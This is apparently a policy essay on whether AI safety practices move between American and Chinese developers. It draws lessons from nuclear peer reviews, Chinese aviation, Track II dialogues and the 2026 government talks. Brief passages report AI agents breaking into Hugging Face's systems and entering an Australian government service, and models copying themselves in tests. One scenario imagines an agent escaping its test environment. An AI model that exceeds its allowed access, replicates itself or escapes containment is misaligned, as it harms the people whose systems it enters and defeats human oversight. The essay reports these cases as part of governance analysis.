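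WANO now reviews each plant every four years and makes a follow-up visit after two. It gives the report to the plant's operator but does not publish it. Since 2014, according to Nuclear Engineering International, WANO has also sent the company's chief executive a confidential rating of each plant, from 1 (the best) to 5. Chief executives compare the industry's performance at WANO's general meetings, where a company with poor results has to face its peers.

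WANO's reviewers can be blunter because their reports are secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body, runs similar reviews at the request of governments, and the results have often become public. Wahlström and his co-authors think this tends to produce a "quite diplomatic report". They also note that many workers see a WANO review as just another burden.

If an operator ignores a WANO report, WANO sends more visitors, writes special reports and can finally confront the company's board, but it can't close a plant. INPO has more power over American plants because its ratings affect their insurance premiums, and it can take an unresolved problem to a body of all the utilities' chief executives.

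Even INPO has needed a regulator's help to make peer pressure work. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, describes how INPO criticised the managers of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In 1987 the US nuclear regulator learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant, which stopped it from earning money. INPO then sent the company's directors a damning letter, and the top executives soon left.

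American plants became much safer in these years. INPO's chief executive testified in 2010 that a typical plant had gone from seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. But regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO can't be credited with all of the improvement.

Secret reviews can also miss a great deal. In 2002 Tokyo Electric Power, a WANO member, admitted that it had falsified safety records for years. The company also owned the Fukushima plant, which a tsunami wrecked in 2011. WANO's reviews had focused on how staff ran a plant rather than on whether its design could survive such a disaster. The reviews now cover how a company manages important design features, but WANO still doesn't judge the design itself, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

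WANO, however, sent its members a report with recommendations six days after the accident began, and within two months every other nuclear plant in the world had replied in detail. AI developers have no comparable way to find out whether a flaw in one company's model also exists in other companies' models.

### Chinese airlines before and after

Chinese airlines were among the most dangerous in the world in the early 1990s. The table shows how much safer they became, using official passenger totals and the death tolls of major crashes. It leaves out a hijacking in 1990 and a case of arson in 2002.

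| Years | Passengers carried | Deaths in crashes | Passengers for each death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 420 million | at least 570 | about 740,000 |
| 2000–2009 | 1.34 billion | about 230 | about 6 million |
| 2010–2019 | 4.4 billion | 44 | about 100 million |

From August 2010 to March 2022, Chinese airlines flew more than 100 million hours without a fatal crash. Then a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. Three years later, China's aviation regulator had not published a final report on the cause.

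Boeing had a commercial reason to help Chinese airlines operate safely, because it wanted to sell aircraft in China and a crash could damage its reputation even if the airline was at fault. Boeing says it has trained tens of thousands of Chinese pilots, mechanics and managers since 1993. China based many of its aviation rules on American ones, and in 2004 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and American companies set up a joint programme with the Chinese regulator to provide training and technical help.

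Airlines also put pressure on each other. In 2003 their main association, the International Air Transport Association, introduced a safety audit, which it later made a condition of membership. Anyone can look up which airlines have passed, but each airline decides who may read its full report. American airlines have to check a foreign partner's safety before they sell seats on its flights under their own names. A Chinese airline that wanted to reach passengers this way therefore had to satisfy its American partner that it was safe.

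Delta bought about 3.5 percent of China Eastern in 2015, and American Airlines bought nearly 3 percent of China Southern in 2017. By then, Chinese airlines had been very safe for years, so these stakes can't explain their improvement in safety.

Chinese airlines also needed their staff to report mistakes. The United States protects pilots and mechanics who report an error, because a near miss can reveal a problem before it kills anyone. Jeffrey Ding told Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds his work, that fear of punishment had kept Chinese staff from reporting. According to his early interviews, China solved this by punishing people more severely for staying silent. Both countries ended up with rigorous reporting through nearly opposite incentives, which suggests that a safety practice can spread without the culture that produced it.

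### Ding's explanation

Ding set out to explain why China has done very well at safety in both aviation and nuclear power, when many people expect an authoritarian and fast-growing country to be careless with dangerous technology. The FAA even held up China as a model while helping India improve its aviation safety.

In his work on weapon locks, he studied whether engineers could share a technology, and in this research he studies why companies would want to. One of his first hypotheses is that safety works differently in industries where companies share a reputation. If one airline's crash makes people afraid to fly, every airline has a reason to help the least safe one improve. Companies do this through international associations, where they can compare results in private.

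The operator of a poorly performing nuclear plant may refuse to share its data if newspapers will print the plant's ranking, but agree if only other operators will see it. Ding therefore thinks "private naming and shaming" can work better than the public kind in at least some dangerous industries. He presented these as initial findings and acknowledged that the associations' secrecy makes them hard to study. That secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reviews work.

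WANO has been active in China. Since 2012, it has had a Hong Kong office that reviews new plants, mostly in China, before they start up. The head of a Chinese nuclear company became WANO's president in 2010. WANO's chief executive later said that Chinese operators' safety culture was "no different" from anyone else's, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO 'as relevant as always' after 30 years, says CEO*. But he was describing his own members and was unlikely to criticize them in public.

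China has never had a serious nuclear power accident, but that is weak evidence that its reactors are safer than average. Reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had major meltdowns, or one for every 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, China's reactors would probably have had none in their roughly 700 reactor-years. More frequent problems, such as unplanned shutdowns, give a better comparison. Ding says China often has the best results in the world on such measures.

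### Other possible causes

Better equipment surely helped improve safety in China, but it was not enough. Chinese airlines replaced Soviet aircraft with Boeing and Airbus models, and Carnegie Endowment (2011) reported after Fukushima that the government was considering importing more advanced reactors, some of which have passive safety features that work even if nobody acts. But in 1992 a nearly new Boeing 737 crashed near Guilin, killing 141 people. The next year an American-designed airliner flew too low on its approach to Urumqi, and an automatic voice warned the crew in English to pull up. The cockpit recorder captured a pilot asking what "pull up" meant before the plane crashed, killing 12 people.

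The pilots needed training, and the company that sold the aircraft was well placed to provide it. Imported equipment is therefore partly a company tie, not a separate explanation. The same was true of nuclear power. Westinghouse agreed in 2006 to sell China its AP1000 reactor and transfer the technology. China built the reactor first, and according to Pan in *The Foreign Service Journal*, the lessons helped American engineers building the same reactor in Georgia.

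Countries that use the same equipment are also exposed to the same faults. China's aviation regulator had learned much from the FAA, but by 2019 it was willing to act first. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March of that year, it grounded the model two days before the United States did.

Strict domestic regulation is a stronger alternative to Ding's explanation. China's aviation regulator can restrict an airline's growth after an accident, and since the late 1990s it has required airlines to analyse recorded flight data, which makes mistakes harder to hide. It also had expert leadership under Yang Yuanyuan, an airline pilot who ran it from 2002 to 2007. But some of China's safety regulation also came from abroad. Pan says that in 1981 the United States began helping China build its nuclear safety regulator almost from nothing, and by the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending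 months or years at the American regulator. The US government provided this help, so a ban on investment would not have stopped it.

A determined government can greatly improve safety without any of these foreign ties, as China did in its coal mines. Accidents killed about 7,000 Chinese miners in 2002 and fewer than 300 in 2020, although the country was mining far more coal. The government closed thousands of small mines, tightened inspections and punished officials after disasters. Nobody abroad cancelled contracts over mine explosions, and no international association reviewed the mines.

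Coal mining is therefore evidence against the idea that China needed foreign companies to make an industry safer. But aviation and nuclear power are more complicated than coal mining, and China could not easily have worked out alone what other countries had learned from decades of accidents. Foreign companies and regulators probably supplied much of that knowledge, and the Chinese state made its companies use it. Foreign companies and regulators had a reason to help because they shared a reputation with their Chinese counterparts. If so, cutting company ties would do the most damage early on, before a country has its own experts and a regulator that can enforce what they know.

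### Which of these conditions AI meets

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examined nuclear and aviation associations and concluded that voluntary safety initiatives can also be an important part of AI governance. But AI companies differ from airlines in ways that affect cooperation between rivals.

Airlines and nuclear operators organised after major accidents. Ding points out that AI has had no comparable accident with a severe loss of life. A smaller incident, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, led Nvidia and more than 30 other companies to form the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). OpenAI's absence differs from the nuclear case, in which the Soviet operators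 joined WANO and hosted its first meeting.

It is also unclear whether AI companies share a reputation across borders. If a Chinese model helped someone cause a disaster, the public might turn against all AI, and American companies would suffer. But customers might also blame Chinese AI in particular and switch to an American supplier. American companies would then gain from the disaster and have little reason to help prevent one.

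Direct competition makes this worse. A power station in Guangdong doesn't compete for customers with one in Georgia, so an American operator loses nothing by helping the Chinese station run better. OpenAI and Z.ai are competitors, and a method that makes a model more reliable may also help it sell. AI companies could still share warnings about particular dangers, but a WANO-style team would see much more than those warnings contain.

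AI developers share less equipment than airlines do, since each leading company trains its own models. This may matter less than it seems, because the World Association of Nuclear Operators helped companies with very different reactors by concentrating on how people ran them. Similarly, a reviewer could ask how an AI developer decides whether to trust a low test score, or who can stop a release, without seeing how the developer trained the model.

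### Who belongs to the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to WANO in AI, and all six of its members are American companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. As of September 2026, it had announced no others.

The entry rules don't mention nationality. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must

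- be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale,
- publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks,
- have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and
- help pay for the Forum for at least three years.

Z.ai might meet some of these criteria, since it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks on safety grounds. Most Chinese developers publish too little about their testing to qualify easily.

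Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about ways to get around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. This resembles how nuclear operators exchange event reports through WANO. But the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes expert meetings, research grants and technical reports, not visits in which one company's staff inspect another's work. Chinese engineers can download the technical reports but don't get the confidential warnings that members share.

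In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were also sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. A Chinese developer that applied to join now would be the kind of company these members use the Forum to guard against.

Other organisations have included companies from both countries. Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined the Partnership on AI in 2018, alongside Google, Microsoft and other American companies. It left in 2020, citing the cost of membership, as relations between the two countries worsened. Alibaba and Google both helped found MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, including tests of how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. MLCommons can spread a common test, but it doesn't send one company's engineers to see how another uses it.

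Other bodies are national or belong to governments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the safety commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers). The World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China launched in July 2026, had 38 members a month later, all of them countries rather than companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, reports that Washington was meanwhile pressing countries to choose between the two camps.

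No association yet seems to do for American and Chinese AI developers what WANO does for nuclear operators, though people still visit. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). But Concordia AI doesn't develop frontier models. An exchange like those of WANO's first two years would send testers from Z.ai or DeepSeek to watch OpenAI's testers at work, and then send OpenAI's testers to Beijing or Hangzhou.

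## Unofficial dialogues and the government talks of 2026

American and Chinese experts, mostly professors, former officials and think-tank researchers, have met to discuss AI since 2019, though testers at Z.ai and OpenAI are not known to visit each other. In September 2026 the two governments began their own talks, which the American side hopes to use to compare ways of testing models before release. None of these meetings requires a shareholding or business partnership, so if they can spread safety practices, cutting company ties does less harm.

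### How a Track II dialogue is meant to work

The American diplomat Joseph Montville named Track II diplomacy in 1981. Its main advantage is that no participant can commit a government. When an official proposes a limit on AI, the other side may treat it as an offer and ask for more, whereas a professor can propose the same limit, hear why it wouldn't work, and drop it.

For a safety practice to spread this way, four things have to happen:

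1. The experts find out whether they mean the same thing by their terms.
2. They agree that a risk is serious, and roughly what to do about it.
3. They take the idea home to people with authority over AI.
4. An official requires the practice, or a developer adopts it.

If each step independently had a 50% chance of success, one idea in sixteen would get through. The first two steps probably succeed more often than that, since the participants control them and chose to come. The third is harder, especially in the United States. China Focus describes two groups of American experts who rarely mix: those who attend the dialogues, mostly with money from private foundations, and those who brief Congress on competition with China. Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government, so their ideas may reach an official sooner, but the official is free to ignore them.

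Most ideas seem to stop at the fourth step. A developer's testing team has to learn of the idea, work out how to apply it and find the time. That is much easier if someone from the team attended the meeting.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The longest-running AI dialogue began in October 2019 between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. According to China Focus, it has had twelve rounds, with nearly 40 experts in the delegations. The dialogue takes no money from either government. Its private funders are the Berggruen Institute, founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest. Andrew Forrest's company sells most of its iron ore to China, so the dialogue relies partly on a fortune made through trade with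 China.

The dialogue started with military AI, and former officials have been prominent in it. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who both worked in Barack Obama's White House, looked back on seven years of these meetings in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). By then, participants were also discussing AI's uses in hacking and biology, which are much closer than military AI to what developers test for.

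The main published result is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Brookings and Tsinghua released it in August 2024 and last updated it in January 2026. Such a list is useful because the same word can cover different concerns. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who promises to improve AI *anquan* might mean preventing accidents, stopping hackers or protecting political stability. An American who hears only "safety" could mistakenly think the two sides had agreed.

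But no developer is known to have changed a test because of the glossary. It also has no obvious route into official use. China Focus points out that no process passes its definitions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government. The essay suggests appointing people to take them to NIST and to TC260, the Chinese committee that sets cybersecurity standards. This would cost little and would at least fix the third step.

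### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

A second series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together scientists rather than security experts. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, convenes it. The first four meetings each ended with a public statement.

| Meeting | What the signatories called for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments should register the most capable models |
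| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI should cross five "red lines": copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, or deceiving its makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare jointly for AI emergencies, make developers show that their models are safe, and pay for independent research on checking such claims |
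| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should provide evidence of safety before deployment, and countries should agree on red lines that others can verify |

A fifth meeting followed in London. Many of the statements were signed by the same senior academics, led by Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google the year before, signed the Beijing statement. They sign as individuals, so their signatures don't bind their employers, though some of the Chinese signatories run organisations that train models, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The big commercial developers in both countries have been much less visible.

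The Ditchley statement asked leading AI developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. This request is the easiest to check, and it seems to have failed, since no leading developer is known to spend that much. In July 2023, before the meeting, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to one safety team, but it broke up the team in May 2024.

The red lines are harder to judge. Two months after the Beijing meeting, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 15 other companies signed the Seoul pledges, which included setting thresholds for intolerable risk. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published thresholds for weapons and hacking in 2023, so the scientists in Beijing were partly endorsing what American companies already did. Their statement may still have mattered in China because it showed that some of the country's most respected computer scientists took these risks seriously.

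In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the red line on self-replication by giving two models the tools to act on a computer and asking them to make working copies of themselves. A model from Meta succeeded in 50 percent of trials and one from Alibaba in 90 percent, and the researchers announced that AI had crossed the red line. Others may reasonably doubt that copying files on request is as alarming as that sounds. Pan and colleagues said they followed the methods of OpenAI and Google. A dialogue may have helped to popularise the term "red line" in China, but the test method came from what American companies had published.

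The closest link between a dialogue and a developer's practice is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 and published its frontier safety framework with Concordia AI the same week. The framework must have taken months to write, so the meeting can't have produced it. Both were probably timed for the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai that weekend. But some of the people who signed the statement led the laboratory, and two years of such conversations probably had some influence on the framework.

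### Singapore, and a private meeting in Geneva

Commercial developers were better represented in Singapore. In April 2025 its government hosted a conference on AI safety research, and 88 researchers from 11 countries signed the resulting *Singapore Consensus*. Press reports listed participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The reports mentioned no commercial Chinese developer.

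The document sorts safety research into three areas: assessing a system's risks, building it to be trustworthy, and keeping control of it once people are using it. It lists problems for researchers to work on, so it gives developers nothing definite to adopt. A research agenda might lead to shared tests years later, but it would then be hard to tell which tests would have existed without it.

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also met privately with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. These talks came closer than the other dialogues to bringing people who run safety tests together with Chinese counterparts. Anthropic was publishing its first safety framework around that time, so its staff could have explained it. But nobody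 has described what the participants told each other, and the Chinese companies that would have had to adopt any safety practice were apparently absent again.

The American developers attended in both Singapore and Geneva, while the Chinese side sent mostly professors. One possible reason is that Chinese companies had little to say about frontier safety in 2023. Another is that a Chinese executive takes a bigger political risk by discussing a company's weaknesses with Americans.

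### Concordia AI as an intermediary

An organisation that talks to developers all year can do more than a two-day meeting. Concordia AI, the Beijing social enterprise that Brian Tse founded, writes in English about Chinese safety work and in Chinese about Western safety work. It has published research with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and ran the safety forum at the World AI Conference in 2024 and 2025.

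In November 2025 Concordia AI also launched a website that tracks dangerous abilities in AI models, starting with 50 models from 15 Chinese and foreign companies. The site covers hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of human control, and relies largely on public tests. It lets a Chinese developer compare its own model with an American one on the same scale, as measured by an organisation in its own country. None of the joint statements has achieved as much, but Concordia AI can only test what is available to outsiders, and it can't make anyone respond.

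Concordia AI has the strongest claim of any dialogue or organisation here to have moved a practice from one country to the other. It helped write a Western-style safety framework for a Chinese laboratory that trains models, and the laboratory then used the framework to assess risks. But only half of the commercial developers that Concordia AI follows report safety results.

Concordia AI faces limits that an American non-profit would not. It is registered in Beijing and works with an official conference, so it has to stay on reasonable terms with the authorities. It also depends on Americans being willing to meet it. If Congress made contact with Chinese AI organisations suspect, as it did contact between the nuclear laboratories after the Cox Report, Concordia AI could keep translating documents but could no longer ask their authors questions.

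### Did expert contact grow as other ties shrank?

China Focus argues that cooperation on AI governance research "did not collapse; it intensified" while relations between the governments got worse. If that were right, experts might be making up for the contact that companies had lost. But its evidence is mainly a list of dialogues that still exist, which doesn't show that cooperation grew.

There is little countable evidence. Twelve Brookings–Tsinghua rounds have taken place since October 2019, a steady rate of about two a year. The documents that the essay cites for them date from 2024. If all twelve had taken place by then, the rate was higher before Donald Trump returned to office than it has been since. Before the London meeting, the International Dialogues on AI Safety met once in 2023, twice in 2024 and once in 2025, which shows no clear trend.

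In a broader count, Concordia AI's spring 2024 report on Chinese AI safety found eight unofficial or semi-official AI dialogues between China and Western countries since the start of 2022. Only two focused on the safety and governance of frontier models. The count shows that a small field was forming, but it doesn't separate the United States from other Western countries, and it stops before most of the recent restrictions.

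Even a clear rise in dialogues could be explained by OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which meetings about AI multiplied everywhere, including between countries that had cut no ties. Showing that experts were replacing companies would require comparing US–China meetings on AI with, say, China–Europe meetings, year by year, and nobody seems to have done this. The dialogues survived the loss of investment, which had never funded them, but so far there is no good evidence that they grew because of it.

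### The official talks of 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and the two sides met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry, complained about American restrictions on China's technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second session.

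The Geneva meeting is one of the few cases where decoupling visibly got in the way of a safety discussion, because Chinese officials used part of it to object to export controls. The objection was natural from their point of view, since a country that asks for help with safety while cutting off chips can look as if it wants its rival to be both careful and slow. Meetings and company ties are therefore not fully independent substitutes, because cutting company ties can use up time and goodwill in the meetings.

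The clearest official agreement came that November in Lima, where Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US Defense Department had published this policy in 2022, but China had not publicly taken this position before. Track II participants had been discussing military AI for five years and may have made the idea more familiar in Beijing. But an American arms-control official had publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment in May 2024, so ordinary diplomacy could explain the result. The statement includes no means of verification, and it concerns armed forces, so it did not require AI developers to change anything.

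### The talks of 2026

Official contact on AI then lapsed until Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The two governments agreed to new talks, but Chow (2026) reported two months later in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they had announced few details. Concern had risen in both countries after Anthropic revealed the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview in April. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI under the Trump administration.

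The government dialogue on AI took place in New York in September, as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent led the two sides, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report on the Chinese commerce ministry's press briefing. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) adds that follow-up work would stay within the trade talks.

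Trump seemed to want little from the talks. On the day of the Washington summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Late the next night, the White House nevertheless published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

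The two governments described the dialogue slightly differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The governments disagreed about what to call the technology even though the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary was by then two years old.

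Putting AI into the trade talks gives the issue powerful sponsors, since He Lifeng and Bessent both have access to their presidents. It also ties AI safety to tariffs and soybeans, so a collapse of the trade truce could end the AI talks as well. The Geneva talks had mostly involved diplomats and security officials. None of these arrangements has an announced role for AI developers.

Bessent also runs the Treasury, which is cutting the investment ties. It proposed its wider investment ban in October 2026, between the Washington and Shenzhen summits. The Chinese government did not publicly cancel the AI dialogue in response. The two policies can evidently coexist for a while, which counts against the strongest version of the worry, that financial decoupling makes safety talks impossible.

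### Did the November round take place?

On November 10 Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be the most direct official attempt so far to share safety practices between the two countries. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not mention testing, so testing may have been something the United States wanted rather than an agreed agenda item.

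Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but it is much less clear whether officials held a separate working session. By November 17, neither government had announced a date for one. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still carried a note that the next dialogue was due that month. By early December there was no public sign that it had taken place. Officials may have met without saying so, or both governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had described the event in advance as a Shenzhen dialogue, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

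The results of the summit are known only from two spoken accounts, both American. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

Bessent gave the other account to CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This covers far more than the Lima statement, which was limited to nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. It would arguably allow an AI system to pick a target as long as an officer, however tired, pressed the button. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military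 AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

There is no public evidence that anyone exchanged a testing method. Abiri argued in Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which suggests that those talks had not started, as far as an informed observer knew. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

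### The incident channel

The incident channel has a clearer purpose than the dialogue. If an AI agent that a Chinese company was testing escaped its test environment and entered an American hospital's network, American officials would see an intrusion from China and might prepare to retaliate. A quick message explaining that it was an accident, and how to stop the agent, could prevent that. Something similar has already happened between friendly countries. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in an internal exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes. The same accident with a Chinese ministry's system would have been far more dangerous.

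As of mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A call might also go unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

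Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get used to talking before an emergency. That fits the experience of nuclear engineers, who could help each other only after years of contact. But a government can report only what it knows, so developers in both countries would have to tell their own officials about embarrassing accidents within hours.

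The two sides would also learn little about safety practice from an alert alone. They could learn more by discussing afterwards what had failed, as nuclear operators do when they share event reports. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, nonsensitive technical information, and incident reports seem well suited to that.

### Are the talks worth having?

Critics say that the people who attend these dialogues already agree with one another. Bengio, Russell and Yao were worried about AI before they met in Venice, so a sceptical executive cannot learn from their joint statement whether other sceptics have changed their minds. Defenders reply that the participants have influence at home. This is fairly convincing for China, where Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who has signed several of the statements, chairs an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance. The argument is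 weaker for the United States, where most of the American participants have had no friends in office since the president changed.

A second complaint is that Chinese participants are too close to the state to speak freely. China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, a network of universities and research bodies launched in February 2025, includes two organisations with direct government ties. China Focus says Western researchers have to wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion. The usual reply is that closeness to the state is also what makes these participants worth talking to. Both points can be true, and which matters more depends on the subject. Americans need people near the government to learn what Beijing will accept, but they can find out how well a Chinese model resists misuse by downloading and testing it themselves.

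People in both countries also suspect that the talks have a hidden purpose. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected more restrictions to follow. The Commerce Department did announce tighter limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit.

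Some American supporters of dialogue make this suspicion worse. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, told an audience in July that talking shows the United States where Chinese AI is going. According to Chow, she asked whether Americans wanted to lose their ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". China Focus similarly advises Washington to think of Track II work as intelligence rather than a concession. This argument may well persuade members of Congress, but it would also give any Chinese engineer who heard it a strong reason not to disclose a failed safety test.

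### Can dialogues replace company ties?

American investors are not known to have passed any safety practice to Chinese developers, so the dialogues have little to replace in that respect. They are better compared with the working contact that a joint laboratory or a long research visit provides. They fall well short of that, because participants don't learn practical skills, such as how to run a hacking test, through conversation alone.

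Other governments have shown what a closer substitute would look like. The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and others formed an international network of official AI institutes in November 2024. The network has run joint exercises in which testers from several countries run the same tests, compare results and discover, for example, that two teams got different scores because they set up the model differently. China is not a member. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes American and Chinese interest in practical next steps, and Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced another public discussion for November 23. A joint exercise on one harmless test would probably teach the two countries' testers more than another discussion.

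The dialogues also owe much to the ties the governments are now cutting. Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped convene the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, once ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, spent years at IBM in the United States. Yao taught at Stanford and Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004. These men can talk easily with American scientists partly because they were once colleagues. There are exceptions, such as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

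Employment and study, not American shares in Chinese companies, produced these people, so the outbound investment rule poses little direct threat to their successors. Visa refusals, travel approvals and the closing of foreign companies' laboratories are more likely to matter. The effect would be slow, because the scientists who lead the dialogues today made their American friends twenty or thirty years ago. A Chinese researcher who is now 30 and has never worked abroad may lead such a delegation in 2045 having met the American participants only at conferences.

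## Whether Chinese and American safety practice has moved apart

On most measures, American and Chinese developers' safety practices are more alike now than they were in 2023, the opposite of what we would expect if the loss of investment, joint research and other contact had already weakened shared safety norms. By 2023 the leading American companies had begun testing for dangerous abilities, while Chinese companies had published almost nothing on the subject, so there was little common practice to lose. Chinese developers have since adopted several American practices, often years later, and American companies have weakened one of their most important promises.

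The table compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with China's leading developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent.

| Practice | American, 2023 | American, late 2026 | Chinese, 2023 | Chinese, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frontier safety framework | Anthropic and OpenAI | All three | None | None at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai as of June |
| Dangerous-capability tests before release | OpenAI and Anthropic | All three | None publicly known | Z.ai, before releasing GLM-5.3's weights; unclear elsewhere |
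| Published safety results | Some, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4 | Usual for major models | Rare | Five of ten leading developers, for at least one model in a year |
| Signed commitments | White House pledges | Seoul pledges, but weaker promises to pause | None known | Seoul pledges (Z.ai); domestic pledges (17 companies) |
| Incident reporting | No AI-specific duty | Duty under California law | Some duties to tell officials | Wider duties to tell officials; little made public |

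### Frameworks and pledges

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks in November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with such frameworks, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates but no Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3, 2026, still found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

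Z.ai broke its promise to publish a safety framework. Companies that signed the Seoul pledges in May 2024 agreed to publish one by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework only partly makes up for this. GCSP's opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes it as requiring tests before release, but the framework is voluntary, so Z.ai can ignore it.

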